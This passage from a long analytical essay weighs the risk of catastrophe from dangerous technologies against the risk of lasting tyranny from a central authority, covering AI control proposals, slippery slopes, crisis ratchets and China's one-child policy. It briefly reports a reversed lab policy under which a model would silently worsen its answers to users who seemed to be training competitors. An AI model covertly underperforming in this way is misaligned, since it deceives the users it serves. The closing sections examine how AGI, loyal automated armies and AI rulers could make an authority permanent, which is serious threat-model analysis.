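The philosopher Bertrand Russell made a similar argument much earlier. EA Forum's entry on the hypothesis traces an early form of it to his speech in the House of Lords in 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He developed the argument in a 1949 lecture, which became the last chapter of Russell (1953), *The Impact of Science on Society*. There he gives four conditions under which a scientific society could be stable:

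1. A single world government has a monopoly of armed force.
2. Prosperity is widespread enough that no region envies another.
3. Birth rates are low everywhere, so that the world's population is stationary or nearly so.
4. Individuals have room for initiative, and power is as widely spread as the political and economic framework allows.

The first and third conditions are connected. Russell expected population to outgrow the food supply. A nation that limited its births would become weaker than one that didn't, and the winner of the next war would take the loser's food. No nation could safely limit its births unless an authority above all of them prevented such seizures. He imagined one that would ration food by each nation's population when the authority began, so that later growth would not increase a nation's share. He called this the logical solution but "totally impracticable" at the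 time. Unlike the rulers who might want fewer people, he wanted to stop growth by birth control rather than shrink the population, and he hoped that prosperity would eventually lower birth rates without coercion.

That is more or less what happened. The world has more than three times as many people as in 1949, but food production has grown faster than population, and birth rates have fallen in most countries without a world government. Russell also thought that without one, scientific warfare would keep lowering the level of civilisation, but there has been no third world war. His record should make us more cautious about claims that only a central authority can solve a problem. But slowing population growth requires only that most families have few children, whereas preventing a Type 1 disaster may require stopping every person who would cause one.

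The same book contains a strong argument against Russell's own first condition. He saw no way for an internal revolt to overthrow a modern scientific dictatorship, because the government would control the food, the police and the army. He still expected such regimes to fail unless they became worldwide, because they suppress free research and so fall behind freer countries in military technology. A world government would have no foreign competitors, so this reason for expecting a dictatorship to fail would not apply to it. Russell had already feared in 1924, in *Icarus or The Future of Science*, that science would serve dominant groups rather than make people happy.

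Foreign competition may also work more slowly than he thought. He predicted that Soviet military technology would be markedly inferior within 15 years. Instead, the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon in 1953 and launched the first satellite in 1957, and it didn't collapse until 1991.

### Caplan's warning

In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25% if that number falls to one. In a post for Econlib (2008), he says that such a regime would be very bad and is probably more likely than most people think.

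Caplan counts a lower risk of totalitarianism among the less visible benefits of having many competing governments. The more visible benefits are that people can compare countries to see which policies work, and that governments have to treat their citizens well to keep people and capital. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* also stresses that nobody could escape a bad world government by moving abroad, though Cato is a libertarian think tank and would oppose a powerful world government in any case. Bostrom himself concedes much of this. If a pernicious ideology or interest group captured a world government, he argues, it might never permit the experiments that could show people a better alternative.

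The figures are guesses, as Caplan says, but they imply that he thinks a single world government is at most 20% likely in the next thousand years, since otherwise the 25% would push his overall estimate above 5%. The gap between 0.1% and 25% doesn't measure the effect of founding a world government peacefully, because some of the worlds with only one country would be ones that a totalitarian state had conquered. A federation that democracies built with care would presumably be safer than the average world government, though no one has the experience to say how much safer.

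The law professor Ilya Somin is less pessimistic. In a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, he puts the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two of establishing a world government at "far less than 50%", but still finds it high enough to make us hesitate.

### Whether surveillance would work, and for whom

Surveillance on this scale would have to pick out very few plotters among billions of people. Suppose it flags 99% of the 8,000 plotters and only 0.1% of everyone else. It would then flag about 8 million innocent people, or about a thousand for each plotter. Bostrom expects that if terrorists had just destroyed a few great cities, the public might accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. To meet even that ratio, the system could flag no more than about one innocent person in 10,000. People who resent being watched or wrongly arrested might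 also turn to violence, adding to the number of plotters.

The record of actual mass surveillance is mixed. In 2014, the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported on the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. But telephone records reveal much less than a camera around everyone's neck would, so this finding is weak evidence against the Panopticon. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, which shows that a democracy can give up a surveillance programme, at least when the programme isn't working very well.

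The people trusted to protect against catastrophe may be dangerous too. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a researcher at an army biodefence laboratory. The researcher had passed the sort of background checks that Bostrom recommends as a partial measure.

Bostrom quotes a warning by the writer Julian Sanchez about cameras that the state installs in every home and activates only with a warrant. Officials might respect the law for many years, but the cameras would still be there when someone less scrupulous took office. Bostrom proposes designing the system so that several independent parties must consent before anyone can use it. If five parties each have a 10% chance of agreeing to an abuse, the chance that all five agree is one in 100,000 when they decide independently, but it could be close to 10% when the same president appoints them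 all.

### Comparing the two risks

Whether a central authority is worth having depends on how much it lowers the probability of catastrophe and how much it raises the probability of lasting tyranny. Based on Caplan's figures, it raises the probability of lasting tyranny by about 25 percentage points over a thousand years. The table shows how much it lowers the probability of catastrophe, assuming a constant yearly risk.

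| Yearly risk without the authority | Chance of catastrophe in 1,000 years | Reduction if the authority halves the yearly risk | Reduction if it removes nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10% | 5 points | 9 points |
| 0.1% | 63% | 24 points | 54 points |
| 1% | nearly 100% | 1 point | 37 points |

If the two outcomes are equally bad, the authority is worth having only when the world is quite dangerous and the authority is very effective. In the most dangerous world, halving the risk achieves almost nothing, because a catastrophe will still happen sooner or later. So Bostrom has good reason to insist on extreme reliability, and people who support a weaker system can't assume his argument supports it too.

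But the two outcomes may not be equally bad. Humanity could recover from the death of 15% of its members, as Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed a larger share of Europeans. If a thousand years of tyranny is more than four times as bad as such a loss, then on Caplan's figures no reduction in the risk of catastrophe would be enough to justify a central authority. The case for an authority is much stronger if the catastrophe is extinction, although Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be even worse.

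A catastrophe could also lead to tyranny. Suppose a divided world has a 60% chance of catastrophe, and after one catastrophe in five the frightened survivors accept an emergency government that never ends. Then the risk of tyranny without a central authority is 12% rather than 0.1%, and creating one raises the risk by 13 percentage points rather than 25. Bostrom makes the related point that a careful surveillance project in calm times might prevent a worse one in a crisis.

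The evidence on catastrophe comes mostly from near misses. Bostrom cites one estimate that nuclear war between the superpowers was more likely than not during the Cold War, but he also cites scholars such as Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, who think the danger was always very low. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted weapons of mass destruction and had plenty of money, yet when it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, it used a harmless vaccine strain. This suggests that a lack of skill has protected people from groups that wanted to do mass harm, and a technology that supplied the skill would remove that protection. The absence of past devastation is only mildly reassuring, because most of the technologies Bostrom fears don't exist yet.

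There is even less evidence on tyranny, since there has never been a world government. Large countries aren't obviously more oppressive than small ones (compare India with North Korea), but they all have foreign rivals, so we can't infer from them how a government without rivals would behave. It is also uncertain whether a world government will ever form. According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), the political scientist Alexander Wendt considers one inevitable. Yet the United Nations has grown from 51 members to 193, so the world has so far moved toward having more countries, which Caplan finds reassuring.

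### Who would control AI

AI might be a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, or it might help people make one. Governments and companies have proposed or adopted several ways of controlling AI, which differ in how much authority they create and how easily someone could revoke that authority.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes non-proliferation, which means keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and hostile states, much as governments guard uranium. Governments that control the chip supply would decide who may buy, and only they could relax the rules. The United States did so in 2025, when it withdrew a rule limiting chip exports to much of the world a few months after issuing it. Schmidt had formerly run Google, and Wang was running Scale AI, which sold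 data to AI developers, so both had ties to the American industry that such rules tend to protect.

Bostrom thinks restricting materials works well while they are scarce, and advanced chips are much scarcer than glass. But suppose a dangerous system needs 10,000 chips today, and better methods cut that to a third each year. After five years it would need about 41. Non-proliferation would have given governments some time, but they would then have to decide whether to give it up or start watching much smaller buyers.

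A single joint project would concentrate authority far more. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes one international institution that alone may develop advanced AI, while its member states ban everybody else from developing it. The members could jointly revoke the institution's authority, at least at first. A member that left later would have no advanced AI and might face an institution that did. In 1946 the United States proposed a comparable authority for nuclear energy, in which no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it expected the Americans and their allies to dominate the authority.

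Companies can restrict access to their models without waiting for a treaty. In September 2026, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the full hacking abilities of its GPT-6 Astra model, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. This gives defenders a chance to repair weaknesses before attackers find them, but it also lets OpenAI decide whose systems get this help first. OpenAI can withdraw a tester's access or extend access to others, and outsiders can overrule it only by passing a law or building an equally good model. The company has a commercial interest in choosing its customers, as well as an interest in not arming criminals.

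The computer scientist Andy Konwinski objected to this kind of control in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026). He accepts that AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but thinks a handful of companies are starting to govern the technology as well as build it. His example is an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Public criticism led Anthropic to reverse the policy, which was possible only because people had learned about it. Konwinski wants a well-funded research commons where scientists can work on the most advanced AI without joining a private laboratory. He co-founded Databricks and Perplexity, which benefit when other firms' models are widely available.

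Konwinski's best argument is that safety depends on error correction, and that medicine and aviation became safer because many people could find and challenge mistakes. This works when a mistake is survivable. An airline can learn from a crash, but nobody could recall an open model after thousands of people had used it to learn how to make a pandemic virus. A commons could keep its most dangerous results secret, but then somebody would have to decide who sees them, and Konwinski doesn't say who.

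Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a different kind of control in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI promised to match it. The evaluators would have access to the companies but no authority over them, and either company could end the arrangement. Coordination on pace would give the leading companies joint influence over how fast everyone's AI improves. Competition authorities could forbid this, but customers and smaller rivals could not. If all the companies slow down equally, the leaders keep their lead, so the proposal suits Anthropic's position even though it could cost the company revenue. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company is trying to catch up, implied that an industry-wide slowdown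 wasn't needed.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 creates the least authority of all these measures. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, and that Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. The companies may have hoped that a voluntary promise would delay binding laws, and Trump could claim to have acted without restricting the industry. Any signatory can leave, no court can enforce the accord, and it doesn't bind companies that haven't signed. It is therefore a small danger to liberty, but also poor protection against a black ball.

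## How policies that each reduce a risk can add up to harm

None of these measures would create a permanent authority by itself, and someone could sensibly support most of them without wanting one. But adopting one measure can make the next more likely, which is what people usually mean by a slippery slope. Even when measures don't affect each other's chances of adoption, they can do much more harm together than anyone expected from looking at each separately.

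### When a slippery-slope argument is sound

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the legal scholar Volokh (2003) defines a slippery slope as any case in which decision A, which you might like, materially raises the chance that other people will make decision B, which you oppose. Because this definition requires only a higher probability, it avoids the objection that slippery-slope arguments are fallacies, which people often make because a first step rarely forces anyone to take the second. Being able to draw a clear line between A and B does little to reduce the risk if other voters are likely to draw it somewhere else.

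On this definition, the argument against A succeeds if the harm of B, multiplied by the amount A raises B's probability, exceeds the benefit of A. Suppose that letting the pandemic agency inspect laboratories would do 10 units of good, and letting it search private homes would do 200 units of harm. The argument against inspections then succeeds only if they raise the chance of home searches by more than five percentage points. Inspections might even lower that chance if, without them, an outbreak would soon occur and the frightened public would demand home searches.

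Anyone who makes a slippery-slope argument has to explain how adopting one policy would make a later one more likely. Among well-informed voters with settled views, it often wouldn't. Suppose 30% of voters want no street cameras, 40% want cameras without face recognition, and 30% want cameras with it. The 40% can vote with those who want face recognition to install the cameras, and then with those who wanted no cameras to block face recognition.

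### How one step leads to another

A first step can lower the cost of the second. In another of Volokh's examples, 20% of voters oppose all street cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want both. But 30% of the last two groups think cameras cost too much, and a proposal needs 55% to pass. Cameras with face recognition get 42% of the vote and fail, while cameras alone get 56% and pass. Once the cameras have been paid for, their cost is no longer an objection and 60% vote to add face recognition, so people who wanted only cameras have helped bring about the result they liked least.

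Information, experience and legal powers can have the same effect as equipment. If guns are later banned, the police can use a register of gun owners to find the homes to search. A government could similarly use a register of AI chips to find computers to seize. Bostrom's mostly unused surveillance system is an extreme case, since a later government would only have to switch it on.

A law that many people break can also create demand for a stricter one. Volokh imagines a vote on banning marijuana in which only half of the voters support a strictly enforced ban, but 60% support a lenient one. After the lenient ban passes, many people break it. A fifth of the voters would prefer no ban, but they dislike widespread lawbreaking even more, so they now vote for strict enforcement, which passes. Nobody's values have changed, and a proposal to legalise marijuana again would fail with only 50% of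 the vote.

Other slippery slopes work by changing attitudes. People who have no time to study a question may reasonably treat an existing law as evidence that experts thought it wise. They may also remember the law's justification as broader than it was. If cameras photograph only drivers who run red lights, some people will conclude that the government may film anything that happens in public. Volokh expects this mechanism to be strongest where voters have no firm opinions, trust the lawmakers and find the subject complicated. All three conditions would probably hold for most measures against engineered viruses or dangerous AI.

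The first step may also change who has political power. Suppose half the population owns guns, and gun owners oppose a handgun ban 80% to 20%, while everyone else supports it 75% to 25%. The ban then has 47.5% support. If compulsory training classes discourage new buyers until only 40% of people own guns, support rises to 53%, although neither group has changed its mind. A new agency shifts power more directly, because its staff and the people it pays will lobby for it to grow.

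Finally, each step may be so small that no one resists it. Few people would spend a weekend campaigning against a restriction on one rare type of rifle, and those who did might look like fanatics. Reporters also lose interest, and may not cover the sixth or seventh step.

Volokh's votes are hypothetical, and he says the subject badly needs empirical research. He also gives real examples, including one from Princeton, New Jersey. In 1993, the vice chairwoman of the health commission there denied that a measure on cigarette machines was the start of a slippery slope towards a total ban on smoking in public places. In 2000, the commission banned smoking in all public places of accommodation, including restaurants. It's hard to tell whether the first measure helped to cause the second, since opinion about smoking was also changing in many places that had taken no such step. Many people are glad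 of the ban, so even if the first measure did lead to it, only those who dislike the ban would see that as a problem.

### Ten measures and their combined effect

The numbers in this example are invented. A country faces a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, and its government considers ten measures that would each cut the risk by a tenth. If a bad authority came to power, people would have a 20% chance each year of removing it, so bad rule would last five years on average. Each measure would also cut that chance by 30%, perhaps by giving whoever is in charge better surveillance or fewer rivals.

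| Measures in force | Yearly risk of catastrophe | Yearly chance of removing a bad authority | Expected length of bad rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 20% | 5 years |
| 1 | 0.90% | 14% | 7 years |
| 3 | 0.73% | 6.9% | 15 years |
| 5 | 0.59% | 3.4% | 30 years |
| 9 | 0.39% | 0.8% | 124 years |
| 10 | 0.35% | 0.6% | 177 years |

Suppose ten ministries each assess one measure against the country as it is today, and each reports that its measure would lengthen bad rule by about two years. Adding these up gives a total of 26 years, but the true figure is 177. The assessments miss about 150 years of expected bad rule because each ministry has left out how much its measure adds to the harm done by the other nine. Once all ten are in force, repealing any one of them, including the first, which seemed to do little harm, would shorten bad rule by 53 years.

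A government that reassessed before each step would notice the problem. The first measure lowers the yearly risk by 0.1 percentage points with a loss of two years, whereas the tenth lowers it by 0.04 points with a loss of 53 years. But it might not stop in time, since by the tenth step the agencies created earlier will have supporters and the public may have stopped paying attention.

All ten policies together could still be worth having. They reduce the chance of a catastrophe within a century from 63% to 29%. But if a bad authority has a 1% chance of arising each year, and ignoring catastrophes, they also increase the share of time the country spends under bad rule from about 5% to 64%. Someone who thinks the catastrophe would be extinction might accept that tradeoff.

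A better option would be to find measures that don't protect whoever is in power. If only three of the ten measures made removal harder, the country would get the same reduction in risk, and bad rule would last 15 years on average. Real measures won't all have the same effect, and some, such as outside audits of the security services, could make a bad authority easier to remove. There may also be slower effects that no ministry would think to count. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) suggests that institutions which move from crisis to crisis lose the expertise they would need to take decisions back from AI, though its evidence is a simulation.

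### Whether powers gained in a crisis shrink back

The economic historian Robert Higgs argues that emergencies expand government in steps like these. According to the Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank, his book *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) describes how the US government grew during the world wars and the Great Depression, then gave back only part of what it had gained, a pattern Higgs calls the ratchet effect. After the Second World War, officials quickly dismantled much of the system of economic controls, but the government kept a very effective income tax and Congress passed a new draft law in 1948. Officials also modeled new programs on those from earlier crises. Hoover's government based a lending agency on one from the First World War, and Roosevelt's government used the new agency on a larger scale.

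Higgs doesn't claim that every crisis has this effect. In the depression of 1893 to 1896, unemployment reached 18%, and unemployed men marched on Washington to demand relief. President Grover Cleveland refused because he believed the Constitution left relief to local governments and charity. So the ratchet also depends on what people think governments are for.

In *Accommodating Emergencies*, Posner and Vermeule (2003) object that the theory lacks a mechanism that lets powers rise but stops them from falling. They think long-term changes in technology and population better explain the growth of executive power, and they point out that individual rights have grown too.

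In the United States, a president can keep a state of emergency in force even when majorities in both Houses of Congress vote to end it. Weitzman (2021) explains that this has been the case since Congress amended the National Emergencies Act in response to a 1983 Supreme Court decision. The president can veto the resolution, and 34 of the 100 senators are then enough to sustain the veto. In 2019, both Houses voted to end the emergency that Donald Trump had declared to get money for a border wall, but he vetoed the resolution and Congress failed to override him. The emergency lasted until he lost the next election and his successor ended it on his first day in office in 2021.

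The evidence on spending is mixed. *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?* (Holcombe, 1993) clearly identified only two ratchets in American figures since 1800, from the First World War and the Depression. Both coincided with a change in the underlying growth rate, which might have had some other cause. *Cyclical Ratcheting in Government Spending* (Hercowitz and Strawczynski, 2004) found that in rich countries between 1975 and 1998, government spending rose as a share of output in recessions and fell back only partly in the expansions that followed. *Crisis, Ideology, and Interventionist Policy Ratchets* (Bjørnskov and Rode, 2019) studied 69 countries and found some evidence that certain crisis policies tend to become permanent, whichever party governs next. But Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the world's largest governments. Commenters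 on Econlib (2014) disagreed about whether its spending shows a ratchet, partly because the answer depends on where the trend line starts.

In *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* (History News Network, 2008), Higgs replies that economists look only at spending and miss changes in institutions and beliefs. His example is a generation of Americans who acquired a taste for power in wartime government and then shaped foreign policy for decades. The reply is reasonable, since a law that lets the police read everyone's messages might cost very little. But counting institutions and beliefs makes the claim harder to test, because one can nearly always find some that outlasted a crisis. It seems that governments often keep some of the powers they gain in a crisis, and that how much they keep varies a great deal.

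### China's one-child policy

Between 1978 and 1980, a missile scientist named Song Jian helped persuade China's leaders that nearly every couple should have only one child. *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010), from the UC Irvine School of Social Sciences, reports that he had trained in the Soviet Union in cybernetics, the study of how to control machine systems, and that Mao's trusted science adviser backed him. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh describes how he adapted the work of the Club of Rome, whose 1972 report had warned that growth would exhaust the planet's resources.

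Control engineers describe a system by its current state, a rule for how that state changes, and an input that the operator can set. For a missile, the state includes its position and speed, and the input is how it is steered. For a population, the state is the number of people of each age, and the input is the average number of children per woman. This let Song's group work out which birth rates would move China's population towards a target. They projected that at three children per woman, the country would have more than four billion people by 2080. They put the ideal population a century ahead at 650 to 700 million, about a third fewer than China had at the time.

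The arithmetic was roughly right, because at three children per woman each generation is about 40% larger than the last. But it assumed that women would go on having three children unless the government did something drastic. It also treated the birth rate as something officials could set like the controls of a missile. Greenhalgh told Marketplace (2010) that Song had used the same formulas for missiles and people, although China had no reliable population data at the time. Liang Zhongtang, a critic, argued in key meetings that many rural families would find having just one child unthinkable, but Song won the debate.

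Greenhalgh may overstate Song's role. The government had already begun urging couples to have only one child in 1979, so he probably did more to make the policy strict and nearly universal than to originate it. Her own paper, *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One-Child Policy* (2003), traces the policy's core ideas to Western science.

The danger was also receding before the policy began. China's birth rate halved between 1970 and 1979 during an earlier campaign for later marriage and fewer births, China Digital Times reports. Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015), in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, reject the claims that the policy caused a dramatic fall in fertility and prevented 400 million births. China's family-planning commission got that number by extending the 1950 to 1970 trend in birth rates, which projected 28.4 births per thousand people in 1998, when the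 actual rate was 15.6. This method credits the policy with the fall in the 1970s and assumes that growing prosperity would not have lowered the birth rate. Thailand had no such limit, and women there went from having more than five children each to about two over roughly the same period.

From 1985, Yicheng county in Shanxi province let couples have two children if they married late and spaced the births. Its population grew by about 21% between the 1982 and 2000 censuses, compared with about 25% nationally. This was only one county, but the result also suggests that a much milder rule than the one-child policy could have limited population growth just as effectively.

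The policy began in September 1980 with an open letter in which Communist Party leaders asked members to set an example and said they expected the programme to last 20 to 30 years. When many families resisted, officials turned to force, much as in Volokh's example of the flouted law. In 1983 alone, doctors performed more than 20 million sterilisations and 14 million abortions, many of them under compulsion. The escalation then partly reversed, and from the mid-1980s the government let many rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl.

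Ending the policy took much longer. By the early 1990s, Chinese women were having too few children to replace their generation. But around half a million people worked in family planning, local governments collected billions of yuan in fines, and officials who missed their birth targets could lose promotions. Wang, Cai and Gu (2013), in *Population, Policy, and Politics*, treat it as a puzzle that China kept the policy even longer than its creators had expected. China did not allow all couples to have two children until 1 January 2016, after 35 years of the policy. Wang, Gu and Cai (2016), in *The End of China's One-Child Policy*, think this change came at least a decade late.

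By then the government could repeal the rule but not undo its effects. Women who had been sterilised in the 1980s were too old to have more children, and most younger couples didn't want more. Births rose to about 18 million in 2016 and fell to about 9 million by 2023.

The case shows that a government can treat a forecast as grounds for coercion, then continue the coercion for two decades after the danger has passed. It doesn't fit the ten-step illustration exactly, because the Communist Party was firmly in control before 1980 and the policy didn't make the party much harder to remove.

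### Emergency powers that ended

Many emergency powers lapse. Vermeule (2008) argues that executives usually gain authority in emergencies, but that legislators and political opponents limit how much. He tested this on three laws passed within a year of terrorist attacks: the American authorisation of military force in September 2001, the Patriot Act, and Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 (listed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Vermeule on Emergency Lawmaking*).

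Expiry dates helped to end some of these powers. Tony Blair's government asked Parliament for the power to detain terrorism suspects for 90 days without charge. Parliament allowed 28 days and required yearly renewal, and in 2011 a new government let the limit fall back to 14. Congress gave expiry dates to 16 of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers, but in 2006, while the fear of terrorism was still fresh, it made 14 of them permanent. The other two lapsed in 2020. The authorisation of force had no expiry date, and presidents were still relying on it more than 20 years later.

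Governments also gave up most of their special powers after the COVID-19 pandemic. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired in March 2022, two years after Parliament passed it. In April 2023, the US president signed a congressional resolution ending the national emergency. Hungary is the usual counterexample. Its parliament let Viktor Orbán's government rule by decree in March 2020. As the pandemic emergency was ending in 2022, the government declared another because of the war in Ukraine.

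In 2020, the American organisation Freedom House reported that democracy and human rights had deteriorated in 80 countries since the Covid-19 outbreak began. It had surveyed experts within months of the outbreak, so the report couldn't show whether the damage would last. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that rates democracies, found that most democracies had respected international norms and that the pandemic's direct effect on levels of democracy in 2020 was limited. By Freedom House's measure, freedom had been declining worldwide every year since 2006, so it's hard to blame the pandemic for the decline that continued afterwards, though governments like Hungary's did take advantage of the pandemic.

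### The harm of refusing a first step

Fear of a slippery slope can also do harm. In 1988, the US Congress banned federal funding for programmes that give drug users clean needles. Opponents feared that these programmes would seem to condone drug use, and some saw them as a step towards legalisation. In 1997, Peter Lurie and Ernest Drucker estimated in *The Lancet* that a national needle-exchange programme could have prevented about 4,400 to 9,700 HIV infections by 1995. Studies of existing programmes generally found no increase in drug use.

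Volokh calls this kind of loss the slippery slope inefficiency. Most people may agree that policy A is good on its own, yet A fails because some of them fear it will lead to policy B. He suggests making B harder to enact rather than rejecting A. For example, a constitutional right to own a gun would let people vote for a gun register without worrying that it would lead to confiscation, as long as they trust the courts to defend that right.

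### What makes a step easier to reverse

The rules for ending a measure can matter more than how intrusive it is. Opponents get a regular chance to end a measure that expires unless renewed, but they have to build a majority to repeal a permanent one. Suppose a power comes up for renewal every two years. If each renewal has an 80% chance of passing, the power will last ten years on average. If renewal becomes a formality with a 99% chance, the average rises to 200 years. American national emergencies have to be renewed every year, and presidents have renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades.

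It also matters whether a measure weakens the people who could end it. A two-week stay-at-home order restricts daily life far more than a law that lets the government postpone elections, but the law is more dangerous because the government can use it to keep all its other powers. In the ten-step illustration, a measure like the stay-at-home order would leave the yearly chance of removal at 20%.

Some measures have effects that outlast their repeal. If the police keep the cameras and database from a surveillance programme, a later government can restart it cheaply. Volokh mentions that a government could deliberately buy cameras that don't work with face recognition, which would make it expensive to add later. Deleting the records and closing the office that collected them would also make the programme more expensive to restart. These precautions don't help when the measure itself does permanent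 harm, as sterilisation did.

A measure is also easier to end if its supporters have said in advance what would show that it is no longer needed. China could have made its birth limits lapse once fertility had stayed below replacement for five years, which would have ended them in the 1990s. The officials who enforce a measure shouldn't judge whether it has met that test, because their jobs may depend on the answer. An independent body has to assess all the measures together, because ten ministries can each be right about their own measure and still miss most of the combined harm. It also has to ask how people would remove a bad government that could use all of them.

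## What could keep a single authority in place for a very long time

No government has ever been permanent. Whether people could reasonably hope to outlast a very bad world authority depends on whether the causes that ended past regimes would still operate. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, lists four causes: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and internal revolt. The paper argues that AGI would make it feasible to build an institution that none of these could end for millions of years.

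### Why regimes have ended so far

Hitler meant his Reich to last a thousand years, but defeat in a world war ended it after twelve. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish invaders and their local allies destroyed it. Foreigners can also change a regime without invading. Japan had almost completely given up guns, but its government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Caplan thinks members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were so obviously richer and happier.

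A world government would have no foreign countries to fear or envy. It has only recently become technically feasible, so Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman treat its absence so far as weak evidence about the future. The best historical comparison may be a state with few outside influences, and a commenter on one of Caplan's posts suggests ancient Egypt. Egyptian kingship lasted nearly 3,000 years, but about thirty dynasties ruled in that time and the country broke up more than once. Isolation seems to have preserved kingship much better than any particular dynasty.

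New technologies can change which values prosper. Farming brought people into larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. Forethought expects such changes to stop once people have invented everything important. New technologies might stop threatening a dominant institution much earlier, because hardly any invention would let a powerless group catch up with it. The printing press is a partial counterexample, since the Catholic Church had presses too and still lost much of northern Europe. But it lost those countries when their princes changed sides, and an institution run by loyal AI wouldn't depend on people who could do the same.

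Revolts succeed when a regime's own supporters join them or stand aside, or when the rebels are strong enough to win anyway. By Svolik's figures, insiders have been the greater danger to autocrats. A loyal automated army would remove that danger, and overwhelming military superiority would protect the regime from everyone else.

### Ageing and succession

Caplan considers succession the key to how long a totalitarian regime lasts. In a post for Econlib (2005), he points out that the Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao. Totalitarian rulers need heirs who believe in the system, but this puts them in a dilemma. If they isolate their heirs from freer countries, the regime falls behind its rivals, but if they let their heirs learn from those countries, the heirs may stop believing.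 Caplan concludes that the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession, and the great political danger is movement towards world government, which would end the dilemma by removing the rivals.

A contributor to Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6* suggests that a dictator's successors are milder because he eliminates everyone who is nearly as ruthless as he is. The Kims may have avoided this by handing power from father to son. But a commenter on Caplan's 2005 post noted that the children of formidable rulers are usually less formidable than their parents.

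Succession can also affect a regime long before the ruler dies. Rush, in *The Khrushchev Succession Problem*, describes a cycle in which stable rule leads to a succession crisis, which is either resolved or brings down the system. Everyone knows the crisis is coming, and this influences how the dictator rules. An ageless ruler would escape this cycle, though rivals who had been waiting for him to die would have more reason to act.

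ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns* reports that Frantz and Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still intact a year later in 87% of cases, compared with 43% when a leader left in any other way. These figures measure whether the regime survived, while Caplan's claim is about how successors rule. The Soviet regime easily survived Stalin's death, yet within a month his successors had announced an amnesty that freed about a million prisoners. A regime can also survive the first year and end soon after. Francisco Franco died in November 1975, his parliament voted for political reform twelve months later, and Spain held free elections in June 1977.

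It is less clear that successors have to be milder. In *A Hard Act to Follow*, Torigian (2023) agrees that the transitions after Stalin and Mao brought more reform-minded leaders to power. But he thinks Khrushchev and Deng won through prestige, manipulation and coercion, so a hardliner might have won the same way. Reform can also be reversed. In Democracy Paradox's *Minxin Pei Warns China Has Descended into Totalitarianism* (2026), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that China is now closer to totalitarianism than to ordinary authoritarianism, although real political reform seemed possible there in the 1980s.

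### How much ending ageing would matter

Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, told 80,000 Hours in 2018 that he had used a database of political leaders to estimate that dictators would rule about four years longer if they didn't age, compared with an average of roughly twelve years now. Few dictators die of natural causes in office, because the ambitious people around them usually remove them first.

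According to 80,000 Hours, Caplan had told the same podcast that an ageless Stalin would have an 80% chance of still ruling Russia. For the period from Stalin's death in 1953 to 2018, this implies a risk of losing power of only about 0.3% a year. At the average rate for Sandberg's ageless dictators, about 6% a year, his chance of still ruling in 2018 would have been under 2%. The two estimates are compatible if Stalin was very unusual. He had killed most of his possible rivals, and Sandberg found that a dictator's risk of losing power tends to fall once he has done so. The average is a poor guide to such rulers. Even if one ageless dictator in fifty could rule for a thousand years, we couldn't learn this from data on rulers who all died within a few decades of taking power.

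Sandberg's estimate also assumes that dictators would face the same threats from other people as before. His averages roughly fit a ruler who has a 6.3% yearly chance of being removed by other people and a 2.1% chance of losing power through old age. If a loyal automated army cut the risk of removal to a tenth, the ruler would last 37 years on average with ageing and 160 years without it. Ending ageing would then add 123 years to his rule, rather than the four it would add at the original risk, because ageing would have become the main threat to his power.

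Age may already be limiting dictators' rule more than it used to. Nyrup, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, finds that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. This could be because medicine has improved or because dictators have become better at keeping power. An AI in charge of a state would have no natural lifespan.

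### How small the yearly risk has to be
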